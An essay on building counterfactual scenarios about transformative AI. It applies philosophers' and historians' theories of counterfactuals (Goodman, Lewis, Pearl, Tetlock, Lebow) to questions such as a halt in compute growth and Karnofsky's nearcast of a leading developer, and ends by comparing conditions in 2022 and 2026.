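# Counterfactual Scenarios for Transformative AI: What Can Stay Fixed and What Must Change

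## What a counterfactual scenario is and what it leaves unchanged

A counterfactual scenario is an account of what would follow if some stated thing differed from the expected course of events. Historians write them about the past, asking, for example, how biology would have developed if Darwin had never lived. People who study artificial intelligence write them about the coming years, mostly to find out how much a law, a shortage or an invention would matter. Whoever writes a scenario changes one thing on purpose and must then decide what happens to everything else. The second decision often determines the scenario's conclusion, although it gets less attention than the first.

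One question of this kind is how fast AI would improve if compute stopped growing in 2027 and developers had to rely on the chips they already owned. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. It has grown exponentially for years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the training compute of leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year.

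Much depends on algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. Whitfill and colleagues put it at about 3.5 times a year, though their 95% interval is very wide, from about 2 to about 37 times. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. On the software tasks of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. One equation connects these quantities:

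growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

All the growth rates are logarithmic. The factor of 0.454 means that ten times the compute, with the same methods, makes the horizon a little under three times as long. If training compute stops growing, the horizon's growth depends entirely on algorithmic progress, which the question does not specify. Three assumptions about that progress lead to very different futures.

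| Assumption about algorithms | Time horizon once compute stops growing |
|---|---|
| They go on improving 3.5 times a year | Doubles about every 14 months |
| They depend on compute for experiments and on researchers, and developers keep hiring at the old rate | Slows until it doubles about every 5 years |
| They depend on compute for experiments alone | Each doubling takes longer than the one before |

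The doubling times are rough estimates calculated from figures in the paper, which deals with slowdowns but not a full stop. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the factor of 0.454 from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the figures for researchers come from OpenAI alone, where staff numbers grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Still, the gap between the rows is large.

Which row applies depends on why compute stopped growing. If investors lose faith in AI, hiring probably stops along with chip orders, since the same investment pays for both. If a law caps the number of chips but investors stay interested, they may fund researchers and better methods instead. A cap in the United States alone would leave Chinese developers free to keep building. A treaty cap would need inspectors and a reason for both sides to sign. The question therefore can't be answered until its author states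 some assumptions about algorithms, investment, law and rival states.

The table also leaves out the possibility of a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the research themselves and algorithms improve very fast with no new chips. This could produce a fast takeoff, meaning a quick passage from AI that matches human researchers to AI far beyond them. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this outcome by assuming, in their main model, that only a shortage of compute holds algorithms back. They acknowledge that others may contest this assumption.

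Most such questions depend on a larger one about transformative AI, meaning AI whose deployment would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term dates from 2016, when Karnofsky defined it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Because readers kept taking it to mean something smaller, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. On those measures, the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes associated with the Black Death and both world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that nobody has made clear what a "comparable" change would consist of. The objection is fair and the threshold remains vague, but the scale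 is clear enough to matter for anyone building a scenario. An author can perhaps leave the rest of the world unchanged until transformative AI arrives, but hardly afterwards, because transformative AI by definition changes the rest of the world.

### Four kinds of statement about the future

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is. Around 2021, Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. These numbers are old and are used here only to show what a forecast looks like. They cover every route Karnofsky thought possible, weighted by likelihood, including worlds where compute stalls and worlds where it does not.

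A conditional forecast describes what is likely if some other event happens. Whitfill and colleagues made one by estimating how time horizons would grow if OpenAI's spending on compute followed the company's own projection, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that path, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

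A counterfactual scenario states what would follow from the event itself, and people easily confuse this with a conditional forecast. The difference lies in what each does with the causes of the event. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, explains it with breakfast. Virmajoki ate oatmeal. What if there had been none in the kitchen? The most likely reason for a kitchen without oatmeal is that nobody went shopping, and then there would have been no bread either. But if we simply take the oatmeal away and leave the kitchen as it was, Virmajoki eats bread. A conditional forecast works like the first answer: the missing oatmeal is news, and it tells us something about the bread. A counterfactual scenario, at least on Virmajoki's view, works like the second. (Philosophers have competing theories of which facts survive a supposition.)

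For compute, the two readings can give very different answers. Someone who learns in 2028 that compute stopped growing the year before will suspect a war, a financial crash or a treaty, and will expect the other effects of whichever it was. Estimating what the stop would do by itself means leaving those effects out. The 2033 date holds under both readings only if whatever slows OpenAI's spending doesn't also have a large effect on AI in other ways.

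A scenario also does not have to be probable to be useful. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, sets out five scenarios that range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. CFG chose them for variety as well as plausibility, so that officials could test a policy against each.

A recommendation written as a scenario has the same narrative form, but its purpose is to describe what its authors want people to do. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, governments delay superintelligence by ten years. Its authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it "a wish list". It would be a mistake to mark such a text down merely because governments are unlikely to follow it. But whether the plan would work if they did is a counterfactual question, which its authors should answer as carefully as anyone else would have to.

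### How a story about the future can be counterfactual

A counterfactual story about the past contradicts a fact, as a story in which Darwin never lived would. The events of 2030 haven't happened yet, so a story about them can only depart from a baseline, the course of events its author expects. In AI 2040 the baseline is superintelligence in 2030, and the delay is a departure from it.

Whether a scenario counts as counterfactual therefore depends on who is writing. In the paper by Whitfill and colleagues, the baseline is the steady compute growth of 2018 to 2025, and the slowdown is a departure from it. But OpenAI itself projected the slower path, so for a reader who trusts that projection, the slowdown is the forecast and continued fast growth is the counterfactual. Two authors may both write "compute grows more slowly" and describe quite different changes. Without a stated baseline, the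 reader cannot tell how large the change is or which events in the scenario would have happened anyway.

### Supposition, background and consequences

Every scenario has three parts. The supposition, which philosophers call the antecedent, is the one change the scenario starts from. The background is everything about the world that the supposition does not mention but the outcome may depend on. The consequences are what the author concludes. To get from the supposition to the consequences, the author also needs principles about how the world works, such as "experiments need compute". These principles are part of the background, though authors often leave them unstated.

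Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals. Clarifying Confusions*, argues that philosophers have worried too much about how the supposition could have come true and too little about how to trace what follows from it. The compute question partly supports this, since it is easy to say what it means for compute to stop growing but harder to trace the consequences. However, the cause of the stop also determined what happened to hiring, so the writer of an AI scenario can seldom ignore the cause entirely.

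Some things that look like background are really consequences. In an example from Finnish history, Virmajoki considers what would have happened to Finland without the Winter War of 1939–40. One can leave open whether Finland would still have allied with Germany later, or assume that it would have. Both questions are legitimate, and no general rule favors one over the other, but readers will be confused if an author doesn't say which one the scenario answers. Algorithmic progress plays the same role in the compute question as the alliance does in the Finnish one, because the supposed change can affect it and it can in turn affect the outcome.

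For transformative AI, four groups of background conditions matter most:

- Compute and algorithms, because each may depend on the other and both depend on money.
- The economy. Growth, wages and interest rates decide how much anyone can invest, and powerful AI would move all of them.
- Law and government, which may forbid, license, subsidise or take over AI development.
- Relations between states, because a country that slows down has to reckon with those that do not.

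Whether a condition counts as fixed can depend on the reader. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, notes that one actor may be able to change a feature of the world that another cannot. For example, a start-up has to treat export controls on chips as fixed, while the government that sets them can change them.

The conditions also interact, so an author cannot safely settle them one at a time. Convergence Analysis points out that an earlier arrival of human-level AI might be preferable if such systems turn out to be easy to make safe, even though a later arrival may look better when considered alone. One study in its review, by Kilian and colleagues, lists 14 features of the world with 47 possible values between them, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Nobody can write out that many, so authors need some way of choosing a background.

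### The minimal-change rule

The usual rule for constructing a counterfactual scenario is to change only what the supposition requires and leave everything else as it was. This minimal-change rule comes from the study of history and world politics. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Tetlock and Belkin (1996) called it the minimal-rewrite rule and asked for suppositions that alter as few well-established facts as possible. The standard example of a supposition the rule excludes is that Napoleon had missiles.

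The minimal rewrite rule is appealing because it stops writers from adding convenient changes. Zhao, in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, describes a dispute over *Darwin Deleted*, in which the historian Peter Bowler removes Darwin from the nineteenth century and concludes that natural selection would have played a much smaller part in biology. Another historian, Bob Richards, objected that Alfred Russel Wallace or some other naturalist would probably have developed a very similar theory. If Richards is right, Bowler's conclusion requires two changes, removing Darwin and making his colleagues less capable, but Bowler states only the first.

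Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that professional observers of world politics rejected accounts of how history nearly went differently when those accounts undermined their own explanations of the past. Writers on AI can similarly choose assumptions that protect their views. For example, someone who wants a halt in compute to look safe can assume that rival states copy it and that researchers lose interest in better algorithms, while someone who wants it to look futile can assume a secret data centre. Each assumption may be reasonable, but adding it makes it hard for readers to tell how much of the outcome is due to the halt.

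Zhao gives another reason for the rule. An imagined world leaves no documents or measurements, so all the evidence about it has to come from the real world, and that evidence is more useful the more alike the two worlds are. It is most useful in what she calls modular systems, where each cause has only one effect and one thing can change without changing the rest. She suggests, as a hypothesis to check case by case, that small rewrites tend to keep historians within such systems.

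Compute doesn't fit that description well, because it has at least two effects that matter here: it allows larger training runs, and it allows more of the experiments that improve algorithms. This shows why Zhao finds the rule ambiguous, since it doesn't specify which things should change least. Suppose a scenario stops the growth of compute but leaves algorithms improving 3.5-fold each year. Measured by how many numbers it alters, this is the smallest possible change, since it alters only one. But if algorithms improve through experiments that need ever more compute, the scenario also changes how AI research works, because researchers would have to find a new source of ideas in 2027, just as compute stops growing, to keep up the same rate of improvement.

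## How to decide which facts survive a supposition

An author following the minimal-change rule keeps the background facts fixed, but the rule provides no test for which facts those are. Philosophers have been looking for such a test since 1947, when Nelson Goodman tried to explain what makes a counterfactual about an unlit match true.

### Goodman's match

It seems true that a dry match nobody ever struck would have lit if someone had struck it. But striking alone doesn't light a match. The match must also be dry and well made, and there must be oxygen in the room. *Counterfactual Conditionals* (Dohrn, 2020) reconstructs step by step Goodman's idea that a counterfactual is true when its consequence follows logically from the supposition together with some true background facts. The difficulty is choosing which facts to include.

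When we suppose that someone had struck a match, we can't keep every true fact, because one of them is that nobody struck it, which contradicts the supposition. Removing only that fact isn't enough, because it is also true that the match did not light. Someone who keeps this second fact, along with the presence of oxygen and the laws of chemistry, has to conclude that the match would have been wet. Logic alone doesn't determine whether to keep the fact that the match was dry or the fact that it did not light.

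Goodman therefore allowed only facts that are cotenable with the supposition, meaning facts that would still hold if the supposition were true. The match's dryness qualifies, since striking a match doesn't make it wet. But whether a fact would still hold is itself a counterfactual question, and answering it requires another judgment about cotenability. Goodman called this "an infinite regressus or a circle" and admitted that he had no solution.

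The compute question is circular in the same way. To know whether the 3.5-fold yearly improvement in algorithms is cotenable with a halt in compute, we would need to know how algorithms would progress if compute stopped, which is the question the scenario was meant to answer. Checking cotenability is still useful because it requires authors to name the facts they rely on, but it won't settle disagreements about how AI research works.

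### The most similar world

In 1968 Robert Stalnaker proposed comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been, instead of listing facts. We find the world where the supposition holds but that otherwise differs as little as possible from ours, and check whether the consequence holds there too. David Lewis gave a more general version in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), in which "If A were so, C would be so" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to ours overall than any world with A but without C.

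Overall similarity is vague, and Lewis considered that a virtue because counterfactuals are vague too. For example, one could say that if Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults. Either claim is acceptable in the right conversation, but not both in the same one.

Kit Fine raised a more serious objection in 1975. The sentence "If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war" is obviously true. Suppose, though, that no nuclear war ever happens. Then the most similar world in which Nixon presses the button seems to be one where a fault stops the signal and life goes on much as before, so the similarity account would make the sentence false.

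Lewis replied by comparing several worlds in which Nixon presses the button. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that the laws of nature are deterministic. Nixon can then press the button only if the past was different or a "miracle" occurs. By "miracle" Lewis meant a breach of our world's laws, such as a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain.

| What happens | How the world compares with ours |
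|---|---|
| A tiny miracle makes Nixon press the button, and war follows | The past matches exactly until just before the press; the future is very different |
| Nixon presses the button without any miracle | No law fails, but the past differs all the way back |
| A tiny miracle makes Nixon press the button, and another stops the signal | The future looks similar but never matches exactly: there are fingerprints, a warm wire and a click on a tape |
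| A tiny miracle makes Nixon press the button, and an enormous one stops the signal and erases every trace | The future matches exactly again, at the price of many different breaches of law |

Since everyone agrees that war would have followed, the world in which it does must count as the most similar. Lewis worked back from this to a ranking of what matters:

1. Avoid big, widespread breaches of law.
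2. Make the region of exact match as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that people care about greatly.

The last criterion answers Fine. A future without nuclear war resembles ours only approximately, and that is not worth a second miracle.

Of Lewis's criteria, writers of AI scenarios most need the one that gives almost no weight to approximate similarity. Suppose an author expects superintelligence in 2030 and then imagines a cap on compute from 2027. The author might add a secret data centre or an early repeal that brings superintelligence back to roughly 2030, because an ending close to the original forecast feels realistic. On Lewis's ranking, that closeness is almost no reason to add either one. A secret data centre would also need somebody with the chips, the money and a reason to build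 it.

However, Lewis fitted his ranking to a case where people already knew the right answer. Nobody knows the right answer for a halt in compute, so similarity is a weaker guide there. The ranking also has trouble with simpler cases. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces to Sidney Morgenbesser, you decline to bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had bet, but this requires the coin to land the same way after a different decision, and Lewis's last criterion gives little reason to hold the outcome fixed. Lewis admitted that he didn't know why the right answer differs among such cases.

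### Reasoning back to causes

For everyday cases, Lewis thought a simpler method usually gives the right result. We keep the actual past until shortly before the supposed event, allow a short transition, and let the laws of nature run from there. The transition is needed because, if a match was actually a foot away from the box, it would have taken some time to get there before somebody could strike it at noon.

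People don't always hold the past fixed, though. Lewis borrowed an example about two friends, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. This second argument is called backtracking because it reasons from the supposition back to a different past. Lewis accepted backtracking in special contexts but held that ordinary counterfactuals exclude it. On the ordinary reading, the quarrel would still have happened and Jim would somehow have overcome his pride. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) argues that Lewis's ranking fails to keep the past fixed in many ordinary cases. That is a problem for his theory, but not for the distinction between the two ways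 of reasoning.

The same thing happens when we ask whether the public would support a treaty to cap compute if the United States and China agreed to one next year. Someone who holds the past fixed will look at present opinion, while someone who backtracks will say that the two governments would never have signed unless something had frightened them badly, and that the same event would have frightened voters. Lewis noticed that English tends to mark the second kind of reasoning with the words "would have to have". A reader who finds that phrase in an AI scenario should check whether the scenario changes the past as well as the future.

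### Setting a variable and learning its value

The computer scientist Judea Pearl starts from causes instead of similarity. Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, illustrate his model with an example in which cooking bacon sets off a smoke alarm and the alarm disturbs the neighbours. An equation determines each variable's value from its direct causes and from hidden factors, such as air currents. To find out what would have happened if the alarm had stayed silent, Pearl keeps the hidden factors as they were, removes the causal link from bacon to alarm, sets the alarm to silent, and recomputes the alarm's effects. The neighbours are probably undisturbed. The bacon is still cooking, because changing the alarm this way doesn't change its causes.

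Hearing no alarm is evidence about breakfast, but taking out the battery beforehand is not. In this example, the probability of bacon is 90%, bacon sets off the alarm 90% of the time, and nothing else does. Someone who notices that the alarm is silent should lower the probability of bacon to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10), or about 47%, while someone who took out the battery should stay at 90%. Pearl calls the first case observation and the second intervention. His method also keeps the result of Morgenbesser's coin toss fixed, because no arrow runs from the bet to the coin.

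The compute question fits the same kind of diagram. Its causes run in a loop, so each variable needs a date:

- a treaty in 2027 and investment in 2026 → compute in 2027
- compute in 2027 → algorithmic progress in 2027
- compute and algorithmic progress in 2027 → capability in 2027
- capability in 2027 → revenue in 2027 → investment in 2027 → compute in 2028

Suppose the baseline has no treaty and plenty of investment in 2026, and we set the growth of compute in 2027 to zero. This cuts the arrows to compute growth from the treaty and from investment, so there is still no treaty and investors have still put up their money. Everything downstream of compute growth needs a new value. Algorithmic progress slows to the extent that it depends on extra compute, which researchers have tried to measure with mixed results. Because compute is flat and algorithms improve more slowly, capability also grows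 more slowly, revenue falls short of the baseline, and investors have less reason to pay for the next round of chips.

Investors still pay for some compute, because the arrow from investment in 2027 to compute in 2028 is intact, so compute starts to grow again after a year. An author who meant that compute stops growing for good has to intervene every year. Investors then keep offering money that can't buy chips, and the diagram has no arrow to show where that money goes. It could pay for more researchers or go back to shareholders, and the choice affects how fast algorithms improve.

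An observer who only hears, in 2028, that compute has stopped growing revises her beliefs about the causes of the halt as well as its effects. In an invented example, before the news she gave a treaty a probability of 2%, a market crash 5%, and a war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, 3%. She thinks a treaty would stop the growth of compute with a probability of 90%, a crash with 40% and a war with 50%. If no two of these happen together and nothing else could stop the growth, the probability of a halt was 1.8% + 2.0% + 1.5%, or 5.3%. The news raises the probability of a treaty to 1.8/5.3, or about 34%, that of a crash to about 38%, and that of a war to about 28%. If an intervention had imposed the halt instead, all three would have stayed at 2%, 5% and 3%.

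Pearl's method doesn't fully avoid Goodman's circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics ask whether one can understand the equations without already accepting counterfactuals. For example, an arrow from compute to algorithmic progress seems to mean that progress would differ if compute did. Still, writing the assumption as an equation helps, because other people can see it and compare it with data.

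### Choosing the route first

Each explanation for a halt in compute brings its own background, and some of the differences are large.

| Why compute stopped | What else has probably changed | How growth could resume |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty | Inspectors can enter data centres, and rival states accept the same limit. Investors may still want to pay for better algorithms | The treaty lapses, or a party leaves it |
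| A market crash | Developers cut research staff along with chip orders. Projects with state funding suffer less | Investors recover their confidence |
| A war over Taiwan | Rival states stop cooperating, and armed forces compete with companies for the remaining chips | Manufacturers build factories elsewhere, which takes years |
| An intervention by the author | Nothing upstream of compute | It resumes the next year, unless the author sets compute again |

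The minimal-change rule can't settle which of these rows to use. It requires a scenario to stay as close as possible to the actual world, and each row has its own closest world. Goodman illustrated the problem by asking whether Jones, if he were in Carolina, would be in North Carolina or South Carolina. Jones is actually in neither, so holding fixed his absence from one state puts him in the other. "Compute stops growing" is just as ambiguous, and the author has to choose how growth stops before the rule is useful. If the cause is a treaty, the rule then excludes a stock market crash that the treaty doesn't require.

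Using an intervention still means choosing a route to the supposed change, namely one with no side effects, and no real event is like that. Setting compute directly shows how much compute alone matters. Estimating what a treaty would do requires setting the treaty instead and letting compute follow. The two calculations agree only if the treaty stops compute completely and doesn't affect AI in other ways, such as by scaring off investors or making governments less secretive with each other.

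Authors shouldn't rely on readers to guess which they meant. Lucas and Kemp ran six experiments and reanalysed four earlier ones. They found that a model that allows people to reason back from an event to its causes matched people's judgments better than Pearl's model did. The experiments didn't test how people should reason. But if a scenario doesn't explain a halt in compute, a reader may well supply an explanation, which may differ from the author's.

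They also mention a case in which the smallest change is clearly wrong. A man with four siblings wonders what would be true if he had more. Under the smallest change, he would have exactly five, but he might just as well have had six. "If compute grew more slowly" has the same problem, because the closest world is one where it grows very slightly more slowly. A supposition about a quantity therefore needs to specify a number, such as the growth rate of compute.

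### What historians require

Tetlock and Belkin, whose minimal-rewrite rule is the historians' form of minimal change, made it one of six criteria for a good counterfactual argument:

- **Clarity.** The author states precisely what changes and what is supposed to follow.
- **Logical consistency.** The principles that link the supposition to the outcome are cotenable with each other and with the supposition.
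- **Historical consistency.** This is the minimal-rewrite rule.
- **Theoretical consistency.** The links agree with well-established theory.
- **Statistical consistency.** They also agree with well-established statistical generalisations.
- **Projectability.** The argument produces predictions that new evidence could test.

In a famous test case for logical consistency, the economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways, because people would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars would almost certainly have built railways too. A similar objection would apply to a scenario in which nobody can make better AI chips but engineers quickly invent a different kind of computer that does the same job.

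Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, accepts the need for clarity and consistency but considers several of the criteria too restrictive. Political scientists have no established laws to derive a counterfactual from, and they don't agree on what a good theory is. Their theories mostly concern structures, such as the balance of power or the constitution of a state, and an author can't alter a structure without rewriting much of history. So the requirement to use theory conflicts with the requirement to change as little history as possible. The most believable counterfactuals rely on small changes, such as an illness, an accident or a wrong turn, but these are random events that no theory of politics covers. Lebow doesn't see this as a weakness, since epidemiologists routinely give a virus arbitrary properties to see which treatments would slow it.

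AI forecasting is in much the same position. A few regularities, such as the growth of training compute, have held for some years, but those years came before the change that the scenario is about. If authors could use only well-established generalisations, they could hardly write about transformative AI at all.

Lebow's own list has eight criteria. He leaves out statistical consistency and projectability, and he asks authors only to say which theories they are using. He also warns, following Tetlock, about long chains of events, because five steps with a probability of 50% each leave about a 3% chance of the final outcome. Three further criteria are Lebow's own, and all apply directly to AI.

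An author should consider what it would take to bring the supposition about, because the required changes might undermine the rest of the scenario. Lebow gives the example of a President Nixon who orders an air strike during the Cuban missile crisis. Nixon would first have had to win the 1960 election, which would have required changes in American politics, and those changes might have affected foreign policy.

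The author should follow the other effects of the supposition. The same hawkish Nixon would probably have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, the Soviet Union would have had no communist Cuba in which to place missiles a year later, and the missile crisis would not have happened.

Finally, the author should consider whether later events would undo the outcome. The Armada historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think that Spain could have conquered England in 1588 but would soon have lost it under the weak Philip III. His weakness gives a cause for the return to the familiar course of history, whereas the secret data centre in the compute scenario had no cause.

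Lebow also separates two kinds of supposition. A plausible-world counterfactual must strike readers as something that could have happened, and it must have a real chance of leading to the outcome. For example, it is easy to imagine Archduke Franz Ferdinand surviving in 1914, because his car stopped beside his assassin as a result of a wrong turn by the procession. A miracle-world counterfactual breaks with what readers think possible. (Lewis uses "miracle" differently, to mean a breach of natural law.) A Cold War without nuclear weapons is a miracle-world counterfactual because it would require rewriting decades of science and politics. Lebow values such cases because they make people think about causes, and he exempts them from most of his criteria.

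The exemption should probably not extend to the supposition's consequences. The political scientist John Mueller argued that the superpowers would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons, and he reviewed the actual events of the Cold War to see whether any major outcome would have been different. But as Lebow points out, Khrushchev would have had little reason to send missiles to Cuba without nuclear warheads. Mueller was entitled to suppose the weapons away, but he should then have worked out how later events would have changed.

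A miracle world suits AI scenarios meant to measure how much one factor matters. A halt in compute with no cause is a good example, though quoting its result as the effect of a treaty would be a mistake. Scenarios meant to advise a government or a company need a plausible world, because their readers have to get there from where they are. The supposition might be that a legislature passes a licensing bill by a few votes, or that a company's board delays a release. Here the quality of the changes matters more than their number, and Lebow would accept several small, realistic changes over a single unrealistic one.

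A treaty that caps compute worldwide is harder to fit into a scenario because it would alter relations between states, which is a structural change. Lebow thinks a plausible supposition can produce such a change only if the author introduces it well beforehand and lets its effects accumulate. A plausible scenario with a cap in 2030 therefore has to diverge from the expected course several years earlier, perhaps with an accident that alarms two governments or a first agreement on inspections. Investors and researchers would also react to those events, so the background would already have changed by the time the cap began.

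## Assuming a world much like today's

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky proposed the nearcast, a kind of scenario that applies the minimal-change rule to almost the whole world. Someone writing a nearcast assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, and asks what companies, governments and researchers should do about it. They usually also assume that the AI arrives soon and is built with methods AI companies already use.

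The name comes from election forecasting, where the website FiveThirtyEight ran a "Now-Cast" that estimated who would win if the election were held that day. This is easier than forecasting the actual result, because it doesn't require guessing what will happen in the rest of the campaign. Karnofsky thought that imagining transformative AI today went a bit far, but that a world only slightly different from the present was worth working through.

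Karnofsky wanted such a method because he found it hard to say what would help. Many actions that are useful under one theory of how AI will develop are harmful under another. A company that slows down, for example, reduces the danger from its own systems but may give the lead to a less careful rival. A nearcast offers a starting point. Once we know what would be best in a world like ours, we can ask which expected differences would change the answer. A nearcast also focuses on the most urgent case. If transformative AI comes soon, the world will have had little time to change and people will have little time to react, so thinking in advance is more valuable. People can also repeat the exercise every few years and compare their conclusions. Karnofsky suspected that they would learn more from this than from refining a single best guess about a world 30 years away, though he didn't claim that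 it was even a "good" way of getting feedback.

One commenter objected that the name "nearcast" borrows credibility from nowcasts. Nowcasts of elections and the weather extend methods that have a record of success, and forecasters soon find out whether they were right. Nearcasts have neither advantage, so the commenter suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA. The objection is right about the name. The methods also differ in what they hold fixed, since a nowcast leaves the world as it is and is close to a measurement, while a nearcast adds transformative AI. But Karnofsky had already conceded that nearcasts would be far less trustworthy than good natural science and would look silly in places afterwards. He hoped that authors could learn to tell robust themes from details, much as one can predict that the planet will warm over several decades without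 knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month.

### The scenario of 2022

Karnofsky took most of his own nearcast from a story by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Its main assumptions are:

- A single company, Magma, is in the lead.
- Magma's leaders have good reason to believe that they can build transformative AI within about a year, but they haven't built it yet.
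- They train it by human feedback on diverse tasks. People approve or disapprove of what the model does on a wide range of work, and training pushes it towards whatever earns approval.
- Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer, and no competitor will deploy a similar but less safe system in that time.
- AI has many new commercial uses, but it can't yet fully automate science and technology. The world economy isn't growing by more than 30% a year, which would be roughly ten times the current rate.
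- Otherwise little has changed. Researchers, for example, still can't say much about what happens inside a model.

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) focuses on a single company, Magma, only for convenience, and he would say largely the same about any other leading developer. The delay before competitors catch up matters much more. Magma may cause a catastrophe if it deploys a dangerous system, but if it refuses to build one, somebody less careful may do so. Without a lead, Magma would have no time for most of the safety measures Karnofsky recommends.

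Even he didn't keep the whole background fixed. In a sequel, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, he added an agency that tracks transformative AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. The agency could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed body, and he admitted that nothing like it existed. A private monitor might be a small addition to the world of 2022, but a treaty body would be a structural change.

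### Why an unchanged world implies a fast takeoff

Karnofsky himself pointed out what follows from combining an unchanged world with transformative AI that is only a year away. The argument goes like this:

1. Transformative AI changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. In the scenario, Magma is about a year from building it.
3. The world at that point still looks much like today's, so earlier AI systems have changed little.
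4. Nearly all of the change therefore has to happen in a short period that begins when transformative AI arrives.

This is a fast takeoff, a term Karnofsky uses here for any very rapid change from a world like today's to a radically different one.

A slow takeoff would change the background. Suppose AI raises the growth of the world economy to 6% a year for two years, then 12% for two years, then 24% for two years. Growth would still be below Karnofsky's 30% line, but the economy would have more than doubled in six years. Such a world would have different companies and probably different laws, and AI would matter far more in its politics. In Goodman's terms, today's background is not cotenable with such a takeoff. An author who writes "everything else stays the same" has therefore assumed a fast takeoff, perhaps without realizing it.

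Slow adoption could keep the world looking much like today's while AI improved gradually for years, but it would presumably delay the effects of transformative AI too. A scenario's author would have to explain why businesses ignored the earlier systems and then rushed to use the later ones. One possible explanation is a threshold of quality. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) notes that people can take up a technology quite suddenly once it is good enough. A scenario could place that threshold just below transformative AI, but this would be another substantive assumption.

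Karnofsky did not believe the real takeoff would be as fast as the one in his scenario, and he called this a key way reality would probably differ from it. Cotra said the same of her story, which she often imagined taking place in the late 2020s. In it, AI produces decades of innovation in months. She thought AI would more likely improve more slowly, with different models specialising in different work and companies continuing to train their systems over years of use.

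Both defended the scenario anyway. Karnofsky argued that it is easier to think about a few very high-stakes decisions, such as whether to deploy one very powerful system, than about a company deciding for the twentieth time that year whether to release something slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous. An author can work out the simple case and then ask how the conclusions change in a more gradual one. Both also thought that the sooner transformative AI arrived, the more the world would resemble the scenario. Cotra thought there was a more than 5% chance that it would arrive within ten years, which was enough for her to take such worlds seriously.

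Forethought, a research organisation, accepts that the world could stay much like today's until AGI (roughly, AI with human-level general abilities) arrives. But it connects this with only one path, a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough. On a second path, AI first speeds up much of the economy, making some people immensely rich and putting many others out of work, and different groups may hold power by the time AGI arrives. On a third, AI first changes how people find information and coordinate, so decision-makers understand their situation much better than anyone can today.

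Forethought considers the silent path overrated because technology rarely advances in large jumps and current systems seem close to being able to transform parts of society. It suspects that people give the path too much attention because it is easy to picture. Karnofsky lists that ease as a reason for using the scenario. Both can be right, since a simple scenario can be a good starting point and still be unlikely, but readers who see only that scenario may come to expect it.

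### How much the world changed between 2022 and 2026

More than four years have passed since Karnofsky wrote, which is long enough to check how well the background of his nearcast has lasted.

| Measure | 2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $150 billion | About $725 billion planned |
| Time horizon of the best AI model at a 50% success rate | Probably below 3.5 minutes | At least 16 hours |
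| Share of Anthropic's new code that its AI writes | A few percent at most | More than 80% |
| Laws aimed at developers of the most capable models | None in force | In force in the European Union and California |

These figures vary in quality. The 2022 spending figure is a sum from the companies' annual reports, and the 2026 plan comes from *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Both include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. The 3.5-minute figure is for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and earlier models were weaker. The 16-hour figure is a lower limit because METR considers longer measurements unreliable with its present tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026). The share of code for May 2026 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026),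 which puts the share in the low single digits before February 2025. That is the company's own count, and writing most of the code is not the same as doing most of the research.

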